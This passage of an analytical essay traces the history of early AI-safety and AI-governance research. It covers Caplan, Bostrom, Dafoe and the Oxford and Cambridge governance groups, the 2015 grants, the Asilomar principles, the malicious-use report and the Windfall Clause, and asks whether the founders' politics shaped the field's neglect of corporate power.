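Caplan's chapter is a problem for the political-composition explanation. He is the clearest libertarian among these writers, and he wrote the piece that deals most directly with concentrated power. Libertarians distrust the state, so the founders' libertarianism could have led them to write more about power, and the critics need to explain why it would have led them to write less.

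Caplan's politics show more clearly in his remedy. He thought inaction was underrated and that uniting the world against catastrophe might be worse than the catastrophe. Bostrom saw the same danger in a world government but thought one might be worth having. Whatever his politics were in the 1990s, by 2005 he was not writing about world order as a libertarian would. Liberty-minded writers have criticised his view ever since. When he later argued that dangerous inventions might require much stronger global governance, The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* attacked his reasoning, and *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argued that a more powerful global government would probably increase existential risk.

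Caplan was also not worried about the danger from AI itself. Years later, an 80,000 Hours host introduced him in an interview as sceptical that AI would bring extreme change or had a meaningful chance of going terribly. A strong fear of state power evidently does not lead a person to take up AI safety or to study how AI might strengthen the state.

A critic can reply that libertarians notice the power of governments but miss the power of companies, and that the field neglected companies. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the related complaint that the dominant approach to existential risk is undemocratic because it is aligned with elites who contribute to the risk.

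The texts give this reply a good deal of support. Yudkowsky saw companies as careless. Bostrom's 2005 list of those who might seize a decisive lead includes a state, an elite group and an individual. A company could count as an elite group, but he did not mention companies. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states, and corporations came up only when a reader asked about them. The "teams" of 2013 could be states or companies. Before the profit-sharing idea of 2014, the nearest thing to a discussion of corporate power was in a 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improved so quickly that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade someone to invest in UberTool, but nobody asked who could hold it to account.

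Politics is one explanation for this gap, but a simpler one is that the founders expected governments to take over AI development. Shulman and Armstrong pictured an "AI Manhattan Project". The economist James Miller wrote in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that an obedient ultra-intelligence "would give a country control of everything", in a passage that appears in the comments on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that serious governments would outspend any private company. Someone who believed this would study states regardless of their own politics.

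Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between two superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. The early writers foresaw the race between superpowers but mostly overlooked the one among companies. Their texts are not enough to determine whether the cause was ideology or a bad forecast, and a libertarian might have been readier than most to assume, without checking, that the race would be between states.

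### How much of the field's work this was

The prediction that the founders neglected these subjects is wrong about races and the power of states, but more accurate about the power of companies. A critic can still object that a few papers are not a research programme, and the page counts support that objection.

The singleton note is 7 pages long, Caplan's chapter is 16 and the race paper is 8. Together they are shorter, at 31 pages, than Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the same book as Caplan's. In *Superintelligence*, the chapters on decisive strategic advantage and on strategy fill about 40 of some 260 pages, and parts of both concern other matters. Page counts are a crude measure and leave out the blog posts and mailing lists where much of the discussion took place. Including those is unlikely to make races and concentrated power the larger subject, since they were full of technical argument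 too.

Apart from Caplan, who did not work on AI, half a dozen writers produced nearly all of this work: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman, Armstrong, Muehlhauser and Katja Grace of AI Impacts. They all worked on other subjects too. Armstrong and Bostrom, for instance, published a 2012 paper on controlling an AI that only answers questions. Neither founder's institute had a team devoted to races or political power before researchers at Oxford and Cambridge proposed a joint centre in 2015. That October, *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* (Dewey, 2015) listed strategy alongside technical foresight and system design, so insiders recognised it as a branch of the field, though hardly anyone worked on it full time.

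The political scientist Allan Dafoe still described scholarly attention to the AI revolution as "negligible" in *AI Governance* (2018), the research agenda of the governance group at Bostrom's institute. For the danger of misaligned AI and the way a race would worsen it, he cited Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and the race model. The newcomers who expanded the subject after 2016 therefore had the founders' earlier work to build on.

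The dates fit poorly with the idea that its small share reflected the founders' politics, though that remains possible. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology, describes 2000 to 2012 as the period when the field was closest to transhumanism and Thiel was one of its main funders. Yudkowsky's essay, the singleton note, Caplan's chapter and Shulman's first papers on arms control all date from those years. The chronology places the field's separation from transhumanism after 2012 and its shift towards a technical research agenda in 2014, so the field turned towards technical work as its ties to transhumanism were weakening.

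## Oxford and Cambridge: governance groups inside the founders' institutes

Oxford and Cambridge's first joint centre for AI policy began with a grants competition. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then promised the charity $10 million for research, and it invited proposals for the first $6 million.

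The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), set no fixed shares for each subject but gave a very rough estimate that half of the money would go to computer science and a fifth to policy. It offered between $500,000 and $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy. Applicants were to compare possible policies on criteria that included strictness, from industry guidelines to mandatory regulations. The suggested tests of a good policy included whether it was enforceable, how far it reduced risk, and whether it avoided "stifling desirable technology development". A funder who wanted to keep regulation off the agenda is unlikely to have paid researchers to study it, though the last test would appeal to people who like technology and distrust red tape.

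Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the charity announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Bostrom won $1.5 million for a joint centre between the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it was the only grant for a centre. The amount was the maximum the call allowed and about a fifth of the total.

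Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Its staff had one political reservation, that drawing attention to AI risk might lead to "counterproductive regulation", though on balance they expected the grants to make this less likely. A year and a half later, after only a brief review of the six winning projects on policy and strategy, Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that it would have funded them directly. If left-leaning effective altruists put power on the agenda, it is odd that the movement's largest funder was so lukewarm about policy work.

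### What Bostrom proposed

The public summary of the winning proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is only 190 words long. The applicants promised to develop policies for "governments, industry leaders, and others" to enact. They wrote that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be very dangerous because of both what the technology might be able to do and "bad actors" such as "irresponsible governments". They pointed out that policy on nuclear fission had often come after the technology. They wanted to design and test "policy and regulatory approaches" before anyone built a superintelligent machine, because some safety strategies might take decades to put in place.

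This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the political-composition explanation, because libertarians do not usually complain that an industry is unregulated. The proposal also covers misalignment and the misuse of power. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 17 May 2015 as the deadline for full proposals. None of the governance researchers who later became well known at Oxford had joined Bostrom's institute by then.

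The weak version has more support. The applicants named only governments as bad actors, and they included industry leaders among the people who would carry out the new policies. Bostrom's earlier writing also doesn't name companies as bad actors. I would not put too much weight on an omission from a 190-word summary, especially since the main donor ran Tesla and SpaceX, which gave the applicants an obvious reason not to dwell on irresponsible companies. Still, nothing in the summary suggests that they saw companies as a threat comparable to governments.

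The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) suggests that so few people had worked on policy before because there had been almost no jobs for policy analysts, whatever their politics. In it, Cecilia Tilli of Bostrom's institute said that the new grants were "enabling policy analysts to engage in the field for the first time". The institute was advertising for policy analysts at the time.

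In December, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in every discipline, gave Cambridge £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The joint policy centre had received about £1 million. The Leverhulme Centre's partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Bostrom's institute as a participant.

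Insiders were behind this centre too. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), researchers at CSER and Cambridge's humanities research centre developed the proposal. The director was the philosopher Huw Price, who had co-founded CSER with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. However, the money came from the Leverhulme Trust, which had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" and had no stake in transhumanism or the AI industry. Critics who attribute the field's priorities to donors like Thiel therefore need a different explanation for Cambridge.

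### From Yale to an independent centre

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, including associates and support staff. Its *Annual Review 2016* shows several people who were already there turning to policy. In April Bostrom finished a paper on openness in AI development, which covered races to develop AI and whether one power or several would end up in control. The philosopher Toby Ord drafted a study of the politics and strategy behind the atomic bomb and their possible lessons for AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, gave evidence to a committee of the British Parliament. That October the committee recommended a standing commission on AI, citing a written submission from the institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

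The prediction that insiders would keep working on the goals of machines is wrong about Bostrom, Ord and Cotton-Barratt. But Stuart Armstrong, the first author of the 2013 race model, was doing technical work in 2016. That year he presented a paper with a DeepMind researcher on how people can interrupt an AI system without the system learning from the interruptions.

The same year, Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, and Carrick Flynn set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. By the end of the year it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. GovAI, its eventual successor, describes the group as based at Yale, but Bostrom's institute had just hired Flynn as a project manager when the group was founded.

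The review for 2016 also announced a plan to recruit a "leading international relations specialist" from a top American university. It does not name the person, but the description fits Dafoe, who moved to Oxford. The Governance of AI Program started there in 2017. In 2018, Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside Bostrom's institute, which replaced both earlier groups. Dafoe wrote most of GovAI's first research agenda, which appeared that year.

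GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021, which probably saved it. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. GovAI carried on under Ben Garfinkel, one of its first researchers.

Most of this growth came from newcomers. Eleven researchers and thirty volunteers joined in one year, while three or four insiders changed what they worked on. But counting heads overstates the newcomers' role, because insiders had already started and funded the change. When the newcomers arrived, Bostrom had already won money for policy work, his institute was advertising for policy analysts, and one of his employees helped to run the Yale group.

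### Allan Dafoe

In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe described how he came to the field. As an undergraduate he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known prophet of the singularity. One graph projected the growth of computing power and marked when it would match a dragonfly's brain, a human brain and all human brains combined. Dafoe thought the comparison with brains was deeply flawed and Kurzweil's view of how society would respond was too utopian, but the graph persuaded him that very powerful computers were likely within a hundred years.

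To study this, Dafoe began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell. The department took a social constructivist approach, which explains a technology by the choices, interests and ideas of the people who make it. He was more interested in technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by a logic of its own and changes society whether or not people want it to. One case in his master's thesis was Japan, which its Tokugawa rulers had kept largely closed until American warships arrived in the 1850s. The rulers had a clear idea of the society they wanted, but they could not keep it under military and economic competition.

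Dafoe moved to political science and spent his early career studying war and peace between great powers. He still talked about AI with friends, and would reassure them that there was plenty of time because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so in 2016. Dafoe had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure, but he decided not to wait and contacted Bostrom.

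Dafoe is a newcomer by the 2016 cut-off, although he had been thinking about advanced AI since he was a student. It is much harder to establish whether his politics differed from the founders'. In the same interview, he described Google, Facebook and Amazon, the three companies that also worried Chiang, as very hard to compete with, and he feared that AI would spread this pattern to other industries. But the consequence he dwelt on was that countries might give up free trade and each protect a national champion, as they once had with oil companies and aircraft makers. A libertarian economist could have the same worry. Dafoe also feared mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that would fire on protesters when soldiers refused to, and people on both the left and the right can object to those.

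Dafoe's case neither clearly supports nor refutes the political-composition explanation. His training differed from the founders' and explains his choice of subject quite well. He had concluded from Japanese history that competition forces societies to adopt technologies they might otherwise refuse. Years later, in reply to the old saying that technology only opens a door, he told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition pushes people through it. A person who believes that will naturally study AI races, so Bostrom didn't have to persuade him.

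A more interesting version of the critics' point is that the founders may have influenced the new group through the kind of scholar who wanted to work with them. Dafoe said in the later interview that constructivists now object to talk of AGI as inevitable because it discourages citizens from imagining something else. He answered that people who try to shape history need a realistic idea of where their efforts will have a lasting effect. He had disagreed with constructivists about this since Cornell, long before he met Bostrom. A convinced constructivist would probably not have written to Bostrom, and I doubt the institute would have been as keen to hire one. That is a real form of founder influence, but it selects people by their theory of technology, which is a poor guide to how they vote.

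### The first staff

The group's other early members came from several disciplines. The table gives their training, how they joined and what is publicly known about their politics.

| Researcher | Training | Way in | Known politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | Law | Joined Bostrom's institute in 2016 and co-founded the Yale group | Ran for Congress as a Democrat in 2022 |
| Miles Brundage | Social studies of science and technology, after work on energy policy | Joined the joint policy centre in 2016 | Unknown |
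| Ben Garfinkel | Physics, mathematics and philosophy | Effective altruism, then a research job with Dafoe | Unknown |
| Jade Leung | Engineering, then international relations | Joined during a doctorate at Oxford | Unknown |
| Jeffrey Ding | International relations, with a focus on China | Joined during graduate study at Oxford | Unknown |
| Baobao Zhang | Political science, especially opinion surveys | Worked with Dafoe while at Yale | Unknown |

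Flynn is the only one of the six recruits with a party affiliation on record, and that record dates from six years after he joined. He ran in a Democratic primary in Oregon and lost, with more than $10 million of support from a political committee that Sam Bankman-Fried financed. The community already included Democrats, who outnumbered registered Libertarians by more than eight to one in the 2014 LessWrong survey, so Flynn's party does not make him the newcomer with different politics whom the critics' explanation needs. One Democrat among six recruits is about what we would expect if the institute had hired from the forum's readers without regard to politics.

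Filling the "unknown" cells by guessing from a person's field would also be a mistake, because political scientists and lawyers hold all sorts of views.

Brundage is hard to classify for a different reason. He had worked on energy policy in Washington and gradually moved to AI, which he considered more neglected, as he told Wiblin (2017) in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. In 2015, while still a doctoral student, he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*. The review makes him an insider by a few months, although most people would call him one of the new governance researchers. He would have counted as a newcomer with a cut-off of 2015, so the distinction doesn't mean much in his case.

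Garfinkel's account is more useful because it separates why he joined from what he later worried about. In *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with Anderljung, he recalled thinking as a student that the philosophy of physics might not be very useful. He had become interested in effective altruism and longtermism, and Dafoe happened to be looking for researchers. At first the case for AI governance rested largely on *Superintelligence*. Later many people, including Garfinkel, began to consider dangers unrelated to accidents. For example, if machines did most jobs, including those in government, democracy might no longer reflect what people want. He noted that Bostrom's book discusses such risks but that they are not its main subject.

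Garfinkel joined the community through its own channels, for reasons the founders would have recognised, and later broadened his concerns to include power. If that was common, it counts against the strong version, which predicts that a group with the same politics will keep the same topics. However, we cannot tell how common it was from one person's recollection. Garfinkel also did not indicate whether his political views had changed in the meantime.

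The way people joined gives some support to the weak version of the explanation. Most recruits came from Bostrom's institute, effective altruism and Dafoe's own academic circle. None of the six was known for earlier work on competition law or trade unions. Politics need not explain this, since a small group with few advertised posts hires people it knows. But a group that recruits this way could easily miss people who would have begun by studying the power of employers or monopolies.

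Several of them later worked for AI companies. Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018, and Leung worked there before becoming chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety institute. Dafoe left for DeepMind in 2021. He was already informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and he told 80,000 Hours that he could influence more decisions from inside the company. He also thought it was worth supporting decision makers with the right character, and he included Hassabis and Legg because of their judgement and concern with safety.

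Critics of corporate power would disagree with this. They want rules that hold regardless of who runs the company, because even a wise founder can be replaced or overruled. Dafoe probably wouldn't object to such rules, since his team at DeepMind also advises on regulation. But his choice fits the weak version's claim that this community preferred remedies that work with the companies. It is less clear that libertarian politics caused the preference. Dafoe thinks the outcome of a crisis will depend on who takes part in the decisions, and anyone who thinks so has reason to want to take part, whatever their politics.

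### Asilomar and the rhetoric of a race

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. Musk, Hassabis and Stephen Hawking were among the signers.

Two of the principles concern races. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate actively so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The other is against an arms race only in lethal autonomous weapons, though people often suppose it is broader. The signers also agreed that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible and that everyone should share in the prosperity it creates. They agreed that people who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes a healthy society depends on, not subvert them. The last principle is close to the common good principle in *Superintelligence*,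 but adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The word "organization" matters because it covers companies, which Bostrom's 2015 proposal had not listed among the bad actors. So by early 2017 founders, company heads and academics were willing to sign a statement against concentrated power in private as well as public hands. Signing committed them to very little, since the principles contain no deadlines or penalties, and nothing about who would decide whether a company had broken them. In his interview with Wiblin, Brundage welcomed the principles but saw a gap between such abstract statements and anything a person could do. He said it wasn't clear how any individual could stop an arms race.

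Later that year the idea of an AI race became much more popular. China published a plan to lead the world in AI, and in September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that such language was dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and talk of one might do some of the same damage. They suggested that AI researchers describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

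Dafoe explained in his 2018 interview that if one government believes another regards AI as a strategic weapon, it has to prepare for what the other might do, even if it doesn't see AI that way itself. He pointed out that Putin had made the remark off the cuff at a televised event about students' science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world. Newspapers mostly left that part out. In the terms of the 2013 race model, alarming talk raises the enmity between teams, which makes them less careful.

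Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave wrote the Cambridge paper. CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018) identifies Ó hÉigeartaigh as the executive director of CSER and Cave as the executive director of the Leverhulme Centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh was an insider who had managed research at Bostrom's institute and led the joint policy centre with Bostrom. Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, was a newcomer.

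Cave is also the newcomer at either university most likely to have had politics like the critics'. In a 2017 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that Europeans had long used claims about intelligence to justify colonial rule, slavery and eugenics. He suggested that people who think the intelligent have a right to rule will naturally fear a machine cleverer than themselves. This suggestion is close to Chiang's argument about projection, and the essay anticipates the history that Gebru and Torres later wrote.

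But Cave's politics were probably not needed to raise the subject of races, since he wrote about it with an insider who had already helped to lead a centre on AI strategy. The two men reached the same warning from different starting points. Ó hÉigeartaigh later looked at concentrated power as well, and his slides for a talk, *AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), list it under the heading of races in contemporary AI.

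### The report on malicious use

The largest joint project of the Oxford and Cambridge groups grew out of the phrase "bad actors" in the 2015 proposal. In February 2017 Brundage and Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, ran a two-day workshop in Oxford on bad actors and AI. A year later they published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with 24 co-authors.

The 26 authors were a mixed group. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Owain Evans of Bostrom's institute and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had all worked on advanced-AI risk before 2016. Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel came from the new governance group. Others belonged to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. Bostrom was not an author. People with quite different views of the state evidently worked on the same subject, and the founders'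 institute had brought them together.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined how someone might misuse AI techniques that already existed or seemed likely within five years. It included short scenarios for digital, physical and political security. In digital security, an attacker might automate messages that trick people into giving away passwords. In physical security, terrorists might turn commercial drones or robots into weapons. Political security covered surveillance and propaganda, including authoritarian governments' use of AI against their own citizens. The report predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new kinds possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. These predictions were the informed judgements of people who knew the technology, and the report did not estimate their probabilities.

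They made four main recommendations:

- policymakers should work closely with technical researchers;
- AI researchers should take possible misuse into account when they choose and publish their work;
- the field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security;
- a wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

None of these would restrain a large AI company very much. The paper also excluded mass unemployment from the start, along with harm that no one intends, such as when competing developers race and neglect safety. This was a reasonable way to limit the scope of a hundred-page report, but it meant that the two groups' most prominent joint publication covered people who abuse AI in much more depth than companies that gain power by selling it lawfully.

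While writing the report, Brundage told Wiblin that it was often unclear whether states or corporations were the bigger worry in mass surveillance. Companies held a great deal of personal data, and opaque algorithms were already influencing loans and court decisions. The 2015 applicants, by contrast, had mentioned only governments. Brundage wasn't sure how to rank the dangers. The biggest actors have the most resources, but a lone attacker answers to nobody, whereas democratic governments answer to citizens and companies to their stakeholders.

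As an idea for further research, the report suggested that developers could keep powerful systems on their own servers and let customers use them only under certain conditions. This would make the systems harder for terrorists and fraudsters to misuse, but the company that owned the servers would decide who could use them and for what.

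## What the Oxford group chose to study

Allan Dafoe drafted the Oxford group's research agenda, *AI Governance*, in July 2017 and published it in August 2018. If the newcomers had brought different politics, it should show in the dangers they studied, the readers they wrote for and the remedies they preferred. The list of dangers grew longer, but the intended readers already worried about superintelligence, as did many of the advisers.

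Dafoe divided the subject into three clusters and compared them to planning a new city. Researchers studying the "technical landscape" work out what AI systems might do and when, as an engineer checks the price and strength of steel. Researchers studying "AI politics" look at how governments, companies and publics will compete, as a city's developers, residents and businesses do. "Ideal governance" covers the arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate well enough to build them, and corresponds to the city's master plan. Dafoe thought this cluster was the least developed.

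### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and misalignment was third. The first was "robust totalitarianism". People's searches, emails, movements and faces already leave a record of what they do and whom they know. If AI makes that record easy to analyse, a government can find and break up an opposition group before it becomes dangerous. Autonomous weapons would then let a dictator rule without the consent of soldiers, which has historically been one check on rulers, so the regime might survive even if its army were disloyal. Dafoe was adding to the work of Caplan, who had asked in his chapter what might let a totalitarian regime survive the death of its leader.

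He thought surveillance could help tyrants but could also let countries check that others are keeping to a treaty on AI. New kinds of encryption, he thought, might let police search data for evidence of a crime without being able to read the rest.

The second danger was war, possibly nuclear, between great powers. A state that expects AI to give its rival a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage, leading to a war nobody wanted. Dafoe called such dangers systemic because they can arise even when every AI system does what its designers intended.

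Dafoe next discussed misalignment, which he thought much more likely if laboratories and countries are racing, and he cited the 2013 race model. The danger from racing depends on the cost of safety. If precautions cost only 1 to 10 per cent as much as developing the system, a modest effort can prevent disaster. At 10 to 100 per cent, much depends on whether companies have good reasons to be careful, which lawsuits and regulation might give them after a few accidents. If precautions cost more than the system itself, competitors will be strongly tempted to skip them, and governments may need much more drastic measures.

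The fourth danger was a slow loss of values through competition. Each competitor repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what will keep it powerful. Dafoe's discussion of tax contains a possible example. Countries competing to attract AI companies might keep cutting taxes and welfare until all of them provide less than their citizens want. This can happen without malice, and no single country can stop it.

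Two of the four risks concern power directly, and races contribute to at least three. The list, which puts totalitarianism first, is much broader than the critics' account would predict. But an insider helped write it: Dafoe thanked Daniel Dewey, who had already named strategy as one of the field's three research areas in 2015, for suggesting this statement of the risks.

### Advisers and readers

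Dafoe thanked 39 people for comments, conversations and related work. They included Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn, along with newcomers such as Jade Leung and Baobao Zhang. At least seven of the 13 people he singled out for special thanks were insiders: Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Toby Ord, Luke Muehlhauser, Owain Evans, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Dafoe credited Shulman with a passage on how AI might strengthen citizens against the state, for example by helping people with neglected opinions find each other and form a coalition.

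The acknowledgement makes it hard to argue that the newcomers put power on the agenda over the founders' objections, even though it doesn't show how much anybody changed, and authors often thank people who disagreed with them.

In the preface, Dafoe says he wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists "who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", including many effective altruists. He advised researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, which is the standard effective altruist test.

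Dafoe had explained the reasoning at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. Most wars are fairly small, but the two world wars account for most deaths in battle, so someone who wants to reduce the harm of war should study the rare, enormous ones. Extinction is the extreme case. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, the future would contain about 10,000 trillion lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then save, on average, 1,000 of them. The numbers illustrate the method, but Dafoe told the audience not to take them too seriously.

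Anyone who reasons like this will rank a biased hiring program far below anything that affects the risk of extinction. A socialist who accepted the arithmetic would make the same choice, so we don't need libertarian politics to explain it. The method still left room for some concerns about rights. Loi and colleagues later argued that longtermists neglect the erosion of democracy, but Dafoe had warned in 2018 that AI could make democracies slide back into totalitarianism.

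### Advice for every ideology

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, tried to give advice that people with different politics could all use. They wrote the first version in 2016, before the Governance of AI Program existed. Their method is named after the vector field, a mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how someone who holds that position should change their priorities on learning that superintelligence is coming.

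Their example is economic equality. If X is the emphasis a person thinks governments should give it today, and Y is the special circumstances of superintelligence, then under Y the person should give it an emphasis of fY(X). Suppose a libertarian starts at 1 on a scale of 10, a socialist starts at 7, and the function adds 2. They end at 3 and 9. They still disagree by six points, but an adviser can tell both to care more about equality without deciding who was right. If every ideology responded in its own way, the function would be no better than a list of separate answers, and the method would be useless.

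Bostrom and colleagues gave several reasons why people should all move towards sharing wealth more widely. Everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who had never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit. Nobody yet knows who will build it, so most people would gain from agreeing in advance to share the proceeds. And the world might become so rich that generosity would cost very little. They calculated that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would give every person $40,000 a year.

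We can apply their figures to the quarrel between the libertarian and the socialist. In 2017, 1 per cent of world output came to about $107 a person, which would not have ended poverty. In the much richer world, it would come to about $8,000. A libertarian who would tolerate only a 1 per cent levy could then do more for the poor than most socialists can hope to do now. The most important thing is that the rich give something rather than nothing. The three authors called this principle epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

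But a guaranteed income doesn't determine who owns the machines. It gives socialists most of what they wanted if they object to poverty, but almost nothing if they object to the power of owners. Choosing which inequality to measure is a political decision, and the function doesn't determine it.

The authors claimed only to be "somewhat neutral", and they included the private interests of influential actors among the positions they tried to respect. They also left out advice that would only tell two sides to fight each other harder, because both would be worse off if they followed it. That rule is sensible for armies, but in a workplace it would exclude the advice that workers should organise against their employers while employers resist. Such a method is therefore unlikely to produce recommendations about labour disputes.

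Another of their principles, continuity, also favours the existing order. Under this principle, a desirable path is one on which wealth and power neither become much more concentrated nor change hands too much. They admitted in a footnote that a random exchange of fortunes would benefit the poor at the expense of elites, but added that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality and have little interest in a few of the poor swapping places with the rich.

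So the method does conceal some politics, but they are hardly libertarian. They are closer to a cautious international civil servant's than to an Extropian's. The paper's other recommendations include guaranteed incomes, coordinated limits on creating digital minds, and, if nothing else would prevent catastrophe, worldwide surveillance or a singleton, an idea Bostrom had been writing about for more than a decade.

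Preventing a catastrophe might require giving someone overwhelming power, but continuity requires that nobody have it, and this conflict remained unsolved. Dafoe acknowledged the tension between security and autonomy in the agenda and asked which arrangements would keep the world safe while infringing least on freedom.

### Companies in the agenda

Dafoe paid more attention to companies than the founders had. In the agenda, he explained why the largest are hard to compete with. A company with good AI attracts customers, the customers supply data, and the data improve the AI. A service also costs a lot to develop but little to provide to another customer, so a large company can undercut a small one. If this continues, a few companies could capture most of the value of AI worldwide. Dafoe expected the public to demand redistribution from them.

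Dafoe even compared misaligned AI to capitalism, as Chiang had, arguing that an AI system can pursue the wrong goal as relentlessly as companies have pursued profit. His examples included Enron's fraudulent accounts, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Chiang had concluded that we should worry about the companies, but Dafoe's point was that the machines might be hard to control, since companies cause such harm even though they employ people with common sense.

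After a few paragraphs on oligopoly, Dafoe turned to what it would mean for countries. He asked, for instance, what the United States could do to reinforce its lead. Elsewhere he asked what public reactions might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", the wording of someone who worries at least as much about bad regulation as about too little.

Forecasts also affected priorities. Dafoe considered domestic politics less relevant if human-level AI came within ten years. He thought the economics of AI mattered most in scenarios where AI did not yet give a military advantage, because he expected security to dominate after that. He thus treated corporate power largely as a problem for a slow transition. This is a version of the founders' expectation that governments would eventually take over, and people on the left or the right could hold it.

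The group was already revising the founders' expectation of a government project. *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018) described a programme co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe that included research on how companies and governments would work together. Jade Leung argued for this research on factual grounds, noting that private companies were the only prominent organisations that had said they wanted to build AGI, and that they were leading the research on it. The newcomers could see that the expected government project did not exist.

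Some subjects are almost absent from the agenda. Dafoe wrote about job losses and retraining but not about trade unions, wage bargaining or the treatment of employees. Racial discrimination appears mainly in a story about Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing the label. Dafoe told the story to show that such patches will not work for more advanced systems, and he did not discuss what the error meant for the people it insulted.

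The AI Now Institute in New York published a report the same year on bias and corporate accountability. Its recommendations included worker representation and protection for whistleblowers, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*. Dafoe also suggested protecting whistleblowers. He proposed that AI scientists be represented in decisions because they might understand the dangers of the system, whereas worker representation gives a say to people affected by it whether or not they are experts.

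### The Windfall Clause

The group's most detailed proposal about companies was the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Bostrom had suggested a simpler version in *Superintelligence*, and the idea of agreeing early appears again in his paper with Dafoe and Flynn. Dafoe cited that paper in the agenda when he suggested that people might agree now to redistribute future wealth. He and Flynn then wrote the clause with four others.

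*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a scale that works like income tax, except that the brackets depend on a company's share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

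In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The promise would have been cheap for a company signing in 2019, because the company would probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost at $649 million, assuming a 1 per cent chance of such profits and a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. At exactly 10 per cent the cost is nearer $1 billion, so their figure implies a rate closer to 11 per cent. Either amount is small for a large technology company. The low expected cost also helps to make the promise legal, since American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was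 likely to cost when the directors approved it.

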